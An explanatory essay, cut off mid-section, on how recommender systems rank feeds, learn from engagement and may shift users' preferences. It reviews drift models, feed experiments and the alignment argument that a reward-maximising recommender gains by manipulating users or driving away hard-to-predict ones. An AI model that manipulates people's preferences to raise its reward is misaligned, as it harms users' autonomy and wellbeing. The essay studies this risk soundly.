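# How recommender systems change user preferences, and why this is an alignment problem

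## How a recommender system learns from its users

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a user and learns from how users respond. Such systems choose the videos on YouTube's homepage, the posts in a LinkedIn or Facebook feed, and the films and products that Netflix and Amazon suggest. Amazon put the first widely known one online in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Recommendations now account for more viewing on YouTube than searches or channel subscriptions do, according to a company post on its recommendation system.

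Recommenders also interest researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. A recommender learns from human behaviour that its own output helps to shape. If a company trains a feed to get clicks, the feed can get more by learning what a person likes, but it might also get more by changing what the person likes. To see how that could happen, and why it is hard to detect, one has to know what the software does between clicks.

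### One cycle, from candidates to retraining

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes the system that orders posts for LinkedIn's 1.2 billion members. The description is detailed enough to follow an imaginary member, Ana, through the system. When she opens the app, it requests a feed.

LinkedIn holds far too many posts to score each one for Ana, so a first stage, called candidate generation, narrows them to a few hundred. It draws these from several sources, both inside and outside her network. This stage can be rough because a later stage ranks the posts it selects. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the same split between candidate generation and ranking at YouTube, and it remains the common design.

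The ranking model then estimates, for every candidate, the probability that Ana will take each of several actions: staying on the post beyond a set time (a "long dwell"), liking it, commenting, sharing. Its main input is a history of up to 1,000 posts that LinkedIn showed her over the past year, each paired with what she did. It also receives the post's popularity, a count of her past dealings with the author and a numerical summary of her profile. LinkedIn combines the probabilities into one score, using weights that express how much each action counts:

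$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{long dwell}) + w_2 P(\text{like, comment or share}) + \dots$$

The system sorts the items by this score, then applies business rules in a last step called re-ranking. On many platforms, this step keeps one author or topic from filling the page. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists fairness and monetisation among the other purposes of re-ranking. The result is a slate, the list of items the user sees. Some newer systems score the slate as a whole. *TGR* (2026), for example, optimises an ordered list for watch time, time in the app, completion and satisfaction together.

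Ana scrolls through her LinkedIn feed. She reads a post about salary negotiation for forty seconds, likes a former colleague's job news and scrolls past the rest. LinkedIn logs each showing of a post as an "impression", labels it with her actions, and trains its model on these labelled impressions. It keeps every impression that got a click and a random tenth of the rest. It updates the model daily on new interactions, so what Ana does on Monday changes how the model scores posts for her on Tuesday and, slightly, how it scores them for everyone else.

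In industrial systems generally, according to *DEGR* (2026), each request within a session runs the full pipeline again, so the cycle repeats many times a day for an active user. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how users' choices shape the data that train the recommender, which then influences their next choices. The log therefore holds responses only to what earlier versions of the system showed users. If no version ever showed Ana a post about pottery, the log contains nothing about Ana and pottery, even if she would enjoy such posts.

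### Why engagement became the training signal

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's choices, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out faults in both. People are not fully rational when they choose, and they can choose only from the options they are offered. When asked what they want, they may misreport it, and the wording of the question can sway their answer.

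Recommenders learn mostly from revealed preferences in the form of engagement, meaning observable use of a service, such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. The reason, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is practical. A company may care about revenue, contented users and perhaps civic goals, but these don't help software decide which post goes third in Ana's feed this morning, because nobody has a good way of measuring how one such decision affects a distant goal. Engagement provides immediate feedback on every post, in enormous quantity. By the essay's estimate, a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos of 20 seconds on average and skipping half of them, leaves a record of over half a million videos.

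Companies also have a commercial reason to use session length and return visits. Both measure attention that a company can sell to advertisers, as another Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes.

Companies have changed which kinds of engagement they count as they gained experience. YouTube's early homepage ranked videos by overall popularity, and the company later relied on clicks. In 2011 it recognised that a click did not show that anyone had watched the video. A tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click through several videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms, and every click would count as a success. YouTube therefore changed its search and suggestions to favour videos that viewers watch over those they click and abandon. When it added watch time to recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 percent, but the company kept the change.

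YouTube later added stated preferences through surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer the surveys, so for most viewers the system uses ratings predicted by a model that YouTube trained for this purpose.

Engagement remains the main signal on other platforms. X's feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, which covered the company's January 2026 announcement. LinkedIn judged its new ranker by time spent, which rose 2.10 percent, and by likes, comments and reshares, which rose 3.52 percent. These signals can differ from what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets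 that an engagement-based algorithm picked for them.

### Three ways to train the ranker

LinkedIn's method is the simplest to explain. Engineers train a model on logged impressions to predict what the user did next. If $p$ is the predicted probability of an action, and $y$ is 1 when the user took it and 0 when she did not, training minimises the average of

$$-\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

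Confident mistakes incur a large penalty. If the user doesn't like an item, a prediction of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 2.3, while a prediction of 0.2 incurs only 0.2. The system then shows the items with the highest predictions. This is called myopic training because only the immediate response counts. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) observed that practical recommenders largely worked this way.

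A recommender that only predicts clicks won't show Ana pottery just to find out whether she likes it, but one that uses bandit methods might. These methods are named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must divide her coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines she has barely tried. A simple rule shows the top-scoring item 95 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. More careful rules add a bonus to the scores of items for which the model's predictions are uncertain. A *contextual* bandit also takes account of who the user is and what she has done lately. Exploration loses some clicks at first but provides information for later recommendations. The Knight essay mentions that it may also lead users to acquire new interests.

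In the standard bandit set-up, the system picks an item in each round, receives a reward, and treats the next context as unaffected by its choice.

Reinforcement learning drops that simplification and trains the system on sequences. It usually models repeated choice as a Markov decision process, in which the current situation and the current action together determine the odds of what comes next. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) sets out the parts of this process for media feeds. Suppose Ana opens a video app in the evening.

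- The state, $s$, is what the system has on record at that moment: the videos she has watched and skipped, for how long, the time of day.
- The action, $a$, is the slate it shows her.
- The reward, $r$, is a number that the designers want to be high, here the minutes she watches.
- The transition probability, $P(s' \mid s,a)$, is the chance that this slate in this state leads to the new state $s'$.
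- The policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the system chooses a slate from what it has observed.
- The discount factor, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

Training looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ over successive requests. Suppose the system can show Ana one of two slates, and the reward is the number of minutes she watches. One slate leads with a compilation of football goals, which she watches for 10 minutes before closing the app. The other leads with the first part of a cooking series, which she watches for 6 minutes, and each of her next two requests adds another 6. With $\gamma = 0$, the football slate is worth 10 and the cooking slate 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the football slate is still worth 10, but the cooking slate is worth $6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26$.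 For the same viewing behaviour, the cooking slate is worth more whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.46.

The discount factor helps set the horizon, which is how far into the future rewards count. A factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of roughly ten requests, because the weights on all future rewards add up to ten, and a factor of 0.99 gives roughly a hundred. Designers can also stop counting rewards after some point, such as the end of a session, as Ie and colleagues do in their main exposition. They warn that very long horizons, such as a customer's whole time with a service, often cause problems for any reinforcement learning method.

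To learn from sequences, many systems estimate a quantity $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after showing slate $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. An algorithm called Q-learning repeatedly moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next slate. Over many repetitions, credit for a reward late in the evening works its way back to the slate that led to it. The difficulty is the number of slates: 300 candidates yield almost 20 billion different sets of five. Ie and colleagues get round this by estimating a long-term value for each item and weighting it by the probability that the user picks that item from the slate. They tested the method live on YouTube and report more engagement than myopic recommendation achieved.

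The recorded state leaves out much about Ana. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends are in the cover photos. Their recorded states can be identical, but Alice will probably be more interested in an article on federal politics.

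### A preference as a vector

The standard way to represent what the record leaves out owes much to a competition that Netflix launched in 2006. Netflix released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the best improvement to its recommendations. The leading entries all used matrix factorisation, which accounts for the ratings by giving each film a few hidden attributes and each user a taste for each attribute. The algorithm infers the attributes from the ratings alone, so nobody has to label them.

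Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use the same idea to describe preferences. A user's preferences form a list of numbers, the vector $u$, and each item has a matching list, $x$. The value of the item to the user is their product,

$$u^\top x = u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 + \dots + u_dx_d.$$

Suppose there are two attributes, funny and informative, and Ana's vector is (2, 1). A comedy sketch with attributes (1, 0) is worth 2 to her, a lecture with (0, 1) is worth 1, and a funny explainer with (1, 1) is worth 3.

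People do not always take the option they value most, so the model turns values into probabilities. In the *conditional logit* model, the chance that a user picks item $j$ from slate $A$ is

$$P(j \mid A) = \frac{e^{\beta u^\top x_j}}{\sum_{k \in A} e^{\beta u^\top x_k}},$$

where $\beta$ governs how consistently she follows her preferences. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random; at very high values she nearly always takes the best item. With $\beta = 1$, and with "watch nothing" as a fourth option worth 0, Ana picks the explainer 64 percent of the time, the sketch 24 percent, the lecture 9 percent and nothing 3 percent.

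A recommender has to run this calculation backwards, inferring $u$ from the slates and the choices. For any one person this is guesswork, because users engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5 percent on TikTok, according to the Knight essay. Carroll and colleagues use "preference" to mean whatever lies behind a person's choices at the moment, and they acknowledge that this may not capture her long-term preferences.

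In the simplest version, $u$ does not change over time. Ana has one true vector, and each click brings the estimate closer to it. Suppose that after three months with the app she picks sketches far more often than she used to. A model with a fixed $u$ treats the new clicks as better evidence of a taste she had all along, but her taste may have changed, and the feed may have helped to change it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models this possibility by letting recommendations shape users' opinions, which can then influence later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues likewise write $u_t$, with a subscript for time, and let each slate affect what the user wants next.

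Daily retraining cannot show whether the system has learned more about Ana or has changed her, because it fits her latest behaviour whatever produced it. Reinforcement learning cannot show this either, though its transition probabilities can capture that certain slates lead to more watching later. Ashton and Franklin make the general point that repeated training on users' responses makes it difficult to know which of the two has happened. Treating every change in the data as new knowledge about the user assumes that the user stays the same while the system learns.

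## How recommendations change what people want

A preference shift is a change in what a person values or chooses. Researchers call it induced when the system's actions cause it. To show that the app induced Ana's growing preference for comedy sketches, one has to rule out more ordinary explanations.

### What else could explain Ana's clicks

The system may have been slow to notice a taste Ana always had. Suppose the app showed her two comedy sketches a week in January and twenty a week in March, once its estimate of her taste had improved. She would click ten times as many sketches even though her taste hadn't changed. Her click rate may also rise, because the system has learned which comedians she likes.

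Ana's behaviour can also change because the slate changes. In the earlier logit example, she picked the sketch 24 percent of the time. Removing the funny explainer from that slate, without changing her vector, raises the probability to 67 percent.

Users can even respond to a post because they dislike it. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that X's feed amplifies posts at odds with many users' own values, particularly those of Democrats. The paper suggests that Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more posts like these. This explanation fits the paper's findings but still needs a causal test.

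When the data cover many people, the average may change because the mix of users has changed. Suppose 600 of an app's 1,000 users pick comedy sketches 80 percent of the time, and the other 400 pick them 20 percent of the time. The average is 56 percent. If half of the second group gets tired of the comedy and leaves, the average rises to 65 percent, although nobody's taste has changed.

Watching people more closely does not fully solve the problem. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that observers cannot infer from a person's behaviour both what she prefers and how rational she is, unless they make normative assumptions. Experiments avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers randomly assign users to different feeds, then ask both groups the same questions or offer them the same choices.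 If the groups respond differently, the feed caused the difference, provided that the same kinds of people dropped out of each group.

### Routes from a feed to a preference

Franklin and colleagues define a preference broadly, as any conscious or automatic mental process that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. In their framework, a person's surroundings and skills shape her preferences, and her preferences and behaviour influence each other. For example, if a chess video starts automatically after one of Ana's sketches and she leaves it on, she may pick up a few terms that make the next chess video easier to follow. Since people tend to prefer activities they find easy, watching may lead her to want more chess, and by summer she might be searching for it. The framework maps possible causes like these but doesn't measure how strong each one is.

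Recommender systems can also influence people more directly, through the ratings they display. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found in experiments that people who saw a high predicted rating for an item tended to rate it higher after trying it than people who saw a low one. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a number seen beforehand pulls a later judgement towards it. If a service trains on ratings, anchoring also makes its predictions look more accurate than they were. For example, if the app predicts 4.5 stars for a film that Ana would have given 3.5, and seeing the prediction leads her to give it 4, the log records an error of half a star when the true error was a full star. Her rating alone doesn't show whether she enjoyed the film more or only rated it higher.

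Repeated exposure can raise or lower a person's interest in something. Familiarity often increases liking, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect, but people also get bored. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) cites earlier evidence that users quickly tire of recommendations that are too similar. A tenth sketch by the same comedian may therefore lower Ana's interest, even though the second raised it.

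A feed also changes what people believe is available. Ana may never look for pottery videos because she doesn't know that good ones exist, and a single recommendation can change that. After a year of 20-second clips, she may also stop looking for documentaries because she assumes the app has none worth watching. In both cases her choices change because her beliefs do. Her underlying taste may have changed too, but clicks are poor evidence of whether it has.

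Recommendations can also change people's moods, and this happens faster than any of these effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, placed small surveys inside people's X feeds while a browser extension changed how many hostile political posts they saw. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, while people who saw more reported increases of about the same size. Ratings of calm and excitement did not change. A survey after the experiment showed no significant differences in emotion, so the effect was probably short-lived. But a recommender that logs what people click while angry may still treat those clicks as evidence of their tastes.

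### Drift without an incentive

None of these routes requires a system that gains anything from changing people. Dean and Morgenstern show how far preferences can move when a user merely reacts to what she sees. They take an assumption from research on political opinion, called biased assimilation: people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Write $u_t$ for the user's preferences and $x_t$ for the item she sees at step $t$, both scaled to length one. The update rule is

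$$\tilde u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta\,(u_t^\top x_t)\,x_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde u_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde u_{t+1}\rVert}.$$

The product $u_t^\top x_t$ is the user's affinity for the item. The step size $\eta$ sets how much one item changes her preferences. Dividing by the vector's length brings it back to length one, so only the relative strengths of her tastes matter.

Scaled this way, Ana's vector (2, 1) becomes (0.894, 0.447), which still puts twice as much weight on funny as on informative. Suppose the system shows her a lecture, (0, 1), with $\eta = 0.5$. Her affinity for it is 0.447, so the rule adds half of that to the informative entry, which gives (0.894, 0.671). Dividing by the length, 1.118, gives (0.8, 0.6). A second lecture adds 0.3 to the informative entry, which gives (0.8, 0.9), or (0.664, 0.747) after division. Ana now prefers informative videos to funny ones. A step size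 of 0.5 is unrealistically large and is used here to make the change easy to see. With a step size of 0.01, the same reversal takes seventy lectures.

If the system keeps showing the same item, her affinity $a_t = u_t^\top x$ follows an exact formula:

$$\frac{1}{a_t^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{a_0^2} - 1\right).$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so any affinity that starts above zero rises towards 1. With the larger step size, Ana's affinity reaches 0.97 after five lectures. If a user starts out mildly disliking lectures, their affinity falls towards −1.

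Hązła and colleagues (2019), whose work Dean and Morgenstern build on, studied this rule for a population in which everyone sees the same content. Even when that content is random, the population almost surely splits into two opposed camps in the long run. With personalised feeds, each user's preferences instead converge on whatever item the system keeps showing her. Where there are fewer items than users, people who started out with different preferences become alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

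Under this rule, a recommender can also score well without knowing much about its users. Dean and Morgenstern measure performance by regret, the total shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1 over all steps. At the larger step size, total regret is about 0.2 if the app shows Ana only sketches and about 1.5 if it shows her only lectures, however long she stays. Showing only lectures adds some regret at the start but almost none later, because Ana's preferences adapt to them. An engineer reading the later logs would conclude that the system had found a user who loves lectures.

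Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different goal, keeping $u_t$ close to the starting point $u_0$. Always showing the closest available item fails because, unless that item matches her preferences exactly, she drifts towards it. The regret, now measured as distance from her original preferences, then grows in proportion to time.

A random mix of items can do better. Suppose the app has sketches, (1, 0), and funny explainers, which scale to (0.707, 0.707). Ana's preferences lie between the two. If the app shows a sketch with probability 3/7 and an explainer with probability 4/7, the pushes balance. To see why, average the effect of the items in a matrix, with $\alpha_i$ for the probability of item $i$:

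$$\Sigma = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i x_i^\top = \frac{1}{7}\begin{pmatrix}5 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{6}{7}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average step lengthens Ana's vector without turning it. Her vector also points in the direction that this matrix stretches most, called its dominant eigenvector. Dean and Morgenstern prove that preferences converge on that direction with high probability, so if a chance run of sketches turns her vector away from it, later items from the mix will usually turn it back.

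The result holds only if the catalogue has items that surround the user's preferences closely enough. Sketches and lectures alone are not enough for Ana. An even split keeps her in place on average but does not pull her back after a chance run of one kind, and any other split moves her to one side. She must also become less sensitive to each new item over time, because with a constant step size she never settles. When these conditions hold, regret grows only with the logarithm of time. The designer also has to know Ana's initial preferences, $u_0$. The app can learn them only by showing her items, and each item changes her preferences a little. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the app can still recover $u_0$ from her reactions.

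All of this depends on the assumed update rule. A user who gets bored follows something closer to the opposite rule, so repeating an item would make it less appealing to her.

Kalimeris and colleagues (2021) add a recommender that reacts to the drift. Facebook summarises their paper, *A framework for understanding preference amplification in recommender systems*, in a research post. They assume that a user drifts slightly towards recommendations that suit her and away from others. The system scores items by matrix factorisation and chooses which to show at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be chosen. They prove that without outside intervention, the user's preferences have no equilibrium, even if her drift is mild. A slight preference for one category can lead to a feed made up mostly of that category.

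In their simulations, a user's chance of liking an item rose towards 100% if it started above 50%, and otherwise fell towards zero. This amplification was stronger when the system nearly always showed the top-scoring items. If a user had some initial affinity for problematic content, the system became more likely to recommend it to her over time, even when such content was a small part of the catalogue. Adding randomness weakens the feedback loop in this model, whereas Dean and Morgenstern's mix can keep a user's preferences steady because the designer sets the odds according to her initial preferences.

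Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a test on a large video platform, lowering the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Exposure fell, and overall engagement rose by 2 percent. These users' clicks may have overstated how much they wanted the videos. Facebook's summary includes no measure of their preferences before and after, so the test does not show that their preferences had drifted.

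### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Most experiments on real users concern politics in the United States. They have found that a feed easily changes what people watch, but that its effect on what they think is smaller and depends on how the researchers alter the feed.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and stocked it with real videos. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four suggestions drawn from YouTube's own recommendations. Some participants got a slanted mix, with three suggestions from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Others got two from each side. The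 researchers surveyed everyone's views on the issue about a week before the session and again right after it, using an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Averaged over the three experiments, conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced suggestions, and liberals chose liberal videos 6 points more often. Someone picking at random from the slanted suggestions would also have shifted by about 12 points. The change in suggestions could therefore account for the whole change in viewing, much as Ana clicks more sketches when the explainer disappears.

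Attitudes barely changed. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the index, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where the slanted mix shifted attitudes in the conservative direction by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video. With the slanted mix, moderates' views also depended slightly on which side the opening video took, so the surveys could detect persuasion when it happened. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing people fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos that either held steady or became more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect.

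These results are strong evidence against the claim that an evening of slanted recommendations radicalises the average viewer. They are weaker evidence about regular use, because the average session lasted 23 minutes and the suggestions did not draw on anyone's viewing history. Liu and colleagues add that they cannot rule out effects on a small, susceptible group.

Piccardi and colleagues targeted a narrower kind of content and found clearer effects. Their browser extension used a language model to check political posts on X for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. In the summer of 2024, the extension left participants' feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts lower in some participants' feeds and added flagged posts to others'. Each treatment had its own control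 group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the historical rise in partisan animosity. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) later published the experiment in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Northeastern University reports the published effects as about 2 points in each direction.

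Random assignment makes a causal interpretation credible, and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have been answering to please the researchers. The size of the effect is much less certain because both intervals come close to zero. The two treatments also had similar effects, even though one cut exposure to flagged posts by 91 percent and the other raised it by only 23 percent. Neither treatment significantly changed likes, reposts or time on X.

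The best-known null result comes from the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to switch some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users saw different political content and engaged less, but Guess and colleagues (2023) found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A related experiment on posts from like-minded sources also found no effect.

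*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) explains why that kind of result is hard to interpret. When researchers switch off people's ranked feeds, those people have already been using them, perhaps for years. If the feed changed them early on and the change lasted, switching it off will have no visible effect. To test for this, researchers also have to switch the algorithm on for people who have not been using it.

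In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which made it possible to test the effects of switching between them. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a feed assigned at random. Among the roughly one quarter who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among people who already used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed changed none of these views, consistent with the Meta result. Neither switch detectably affected party identification or hostility between the parties.

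Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of users who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of users who had not. The effect can therefore outlast the algorithm, partly because users still see posts from the accounts they followed while using it.

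However, the two groups may differ in other ways, because the ranked feed was X's default and the chronological users had chosen to switch. Reweighting the sample to match the groups on age, education and other background traits did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it. The direction of the effect is also specific to X in 2023, where the algorithm favoured conservative posts. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

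### Tastes, small steps and horizons

These experiments mostly measured opinions rather than the tastes a recommender works with. To learn whether Ana's taste had changed, a researcher could look at what she now picks from a slate she has seen before. The viewing choices in the YouTube experiments don't allow that comparison, because the groups chose from different slates. The list of accounts each user follows on X is better evidence, since people build it themselves and it persists when the feed changes. But the algorithm also showed users accounts they might never have come across, and someone could follow one of those without any change in taste. A better test would give people different feeds for some months and then offer everyone the same slate.

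Time matters because small changes in preference accumulate. With a step size of 0.01 in Dean and Morgenstern's rule, ten lectures raise Ana's affinity for lectures from 0.45 to only 0.48. A survey at that point would probably miss the change, but after seventy lectures she prefers them to comedy. Null results over 23 minutes, or even seven weeks, are equally compatible with this kind of slow drift and with no drift.

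An experiment on a few thousand users also leaves the supply of content largely unchanged, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about their own design. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, the people who make videos and write posts would adjust what they produce.

Researchers have compared slanted suggestions with balanced ones, feeds containing more and fewer hostile posts, and ranked feeds with chronological ones. None of these experiments compared a myopic ranker with one trained on longer-term rewards, though that comparison matters for alignment. Ie and colleagues did compare the two live on YouTube, but they report the effect on engagement, not on users' preferences. The experiments therefore give reason to think that a feed can change some of its users, but they don't show whether a system trained on longer-term rewards would change them more.

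## Why changing a user's preferences can raise the reward

A system trained on longer-term rewards might change its users more because doing so could increase its reward. The best-known version of this argument is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He considers a social media algorithm designed to maximise clicks. Russell thinks it can get more clicks by changing what a user likes than by just learning what she likes and showing her that: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." If the algorithm can predict what a user will click on, it can keep showing it to her. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the algorithm gets more clicks when users become more extreme. In his account, the user's mind is the algorithm's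 environment, and the algorithm learns to modify it to increase its reward.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) name this passage as the origin of their paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*. They call it an example of the observer effect, in which measuring something disturbs it. Russell also claims that the consequences include the resurgence of fascism. That claim needs separate evidence, because an argument about rewards can establish at most that a system would score higher if it changed people in certain ways.

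Two years before Russell's book, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) made a similar argument about social networks in *Unknowable Manipulators*. They treated the choice of posts as a reinforcement learning problem whose state includes an estimate of the user's mental state. A post can then alter the user's mental state and, through it, later rewards. One of their examples is an algorithm rewarded for selling energy drinks. It could advertise them to a student who is awake late before her exams, but over a longer horizon it might sell more by showing her things that ruin her sleep. Her taste in drinks need not change, so the argument applies to any lasting feature of a person that affects how she responds. Albanie and colleagues ran no experiment on this, but they pointed to game-playing systems, such as one that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner.

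### What makes one preference pay better than another

Russell's word "predictable" needs qualifying, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives the system no reward. Predictability raises the reward when it helps the system choose posts the user will click on. Suppose Ana wants politics on half of her evenings and sport on the other half. She clicks on 80 percent of the posts about the topic she wants that evening, and on none of the others. A system that can't tell which topic she wants averages 0.4 clicks per post, whichever it picks. If Ana comes to want politics every evening, the system can average 0.8 by always showing her politics, even though she still clicks on the same share of posts about the topic she wants.

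Users who click more often bring more reward, even when the system already knows their preferences perfectly. If comedy fans click on six sketches in ten and pottery fans on three pottery videos in ten, the recommender gets twice as many clicks per recommendation from a comedy fan. A user can also be both easier to predict and more likely to click. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) suggest that it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on. If so, a recommender could get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions. The experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues does not support this suggestion so far, since the users it made angrier did not engage significantly more.

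Whether changing a user's preferences raises the reward also depends on the catalogue. An app with ten thousand comedy sketches and forty pottery videos can serve a comedy fan for years, while a pottery fan who watches two videos a day runs out in under three weeks. So a change in taste that is profitable for one company may lose money for another.

### Two topics, one user

In each of these cases, the system must first give up some reward, because it has to show things that the user doesn't yet like. An example shows when this raises the total reward. Suppose an app shows Ana one post at a time and gets a reward of 1 for each click. She clicks on topic A with probability 0.4, however often she sees it. She clicks on topic B with probability 0.1 at first, and each showing adds 0.1 until the probability reaches 0.7.

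| Showing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click on B, if the app always shows B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total expected clicks, always B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Total expected clicks, always A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Over the first three showings, B gets 0.6 fewer expected clicks than the other choice would. It starts to make up the difference with the fifth showing. The two choices tie at 2.8 expected clicks after seven showings, and B is ahead from the eighth on, when the totals are 3.5 and 3.2.

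If the rewards go on for ever, the discount factor $\gamma$ decides. Always showing A is worth $0.4/(1-\gamma)$. Showing B earns a stream of 0.1 from the start, a second stream of 0.1 from the second showing, and so on up to seven streams, which comes to

$$0.1\,\frac{1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^6}{1-\gamma}.$$

B is therefore better when $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^6$ exceeds 4, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.80. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always showing B is worth 5.2, compared with 4.0 for always showing A.

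A myopic system compares 0.4 with 0.1 and shows A. The comparison is the same next time, so it never shows B unless it explores. Suppose it picks a topic at random 5 percent of the time, as in the simple bandit rule described earlier. It then shows B about once in forty requests. After four such showings, or about 160 requests, Ana clicks on B half the time. If the system's estimates keep up with this change, it switches to B for good. It has then changed Ana's preferences by accident, without giving any weight to future clicks.

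The arithmetic is also the same regardless of why Ana clicks more. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post about Russell's claim, points out that an algorithm can gain by introducing someone to a good YouTube channel without changing what she wants. Topic B could be such a channel, or it could be conspiracy videos she would rather not have got into. If the reward counts only clicks, the incentive to show B is equally strong in both cases.

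### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

When Ana starts clicking on B, the app's training data change because of what the app showed her. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. In a recommender, individual users' interests can change, as Ana's do, or the mix of users can change, as when people tired of comedy leave the app. Either change could help the system perform better. For instance, if some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, the system can improve its accuracy by driving away those who are harder to predict.

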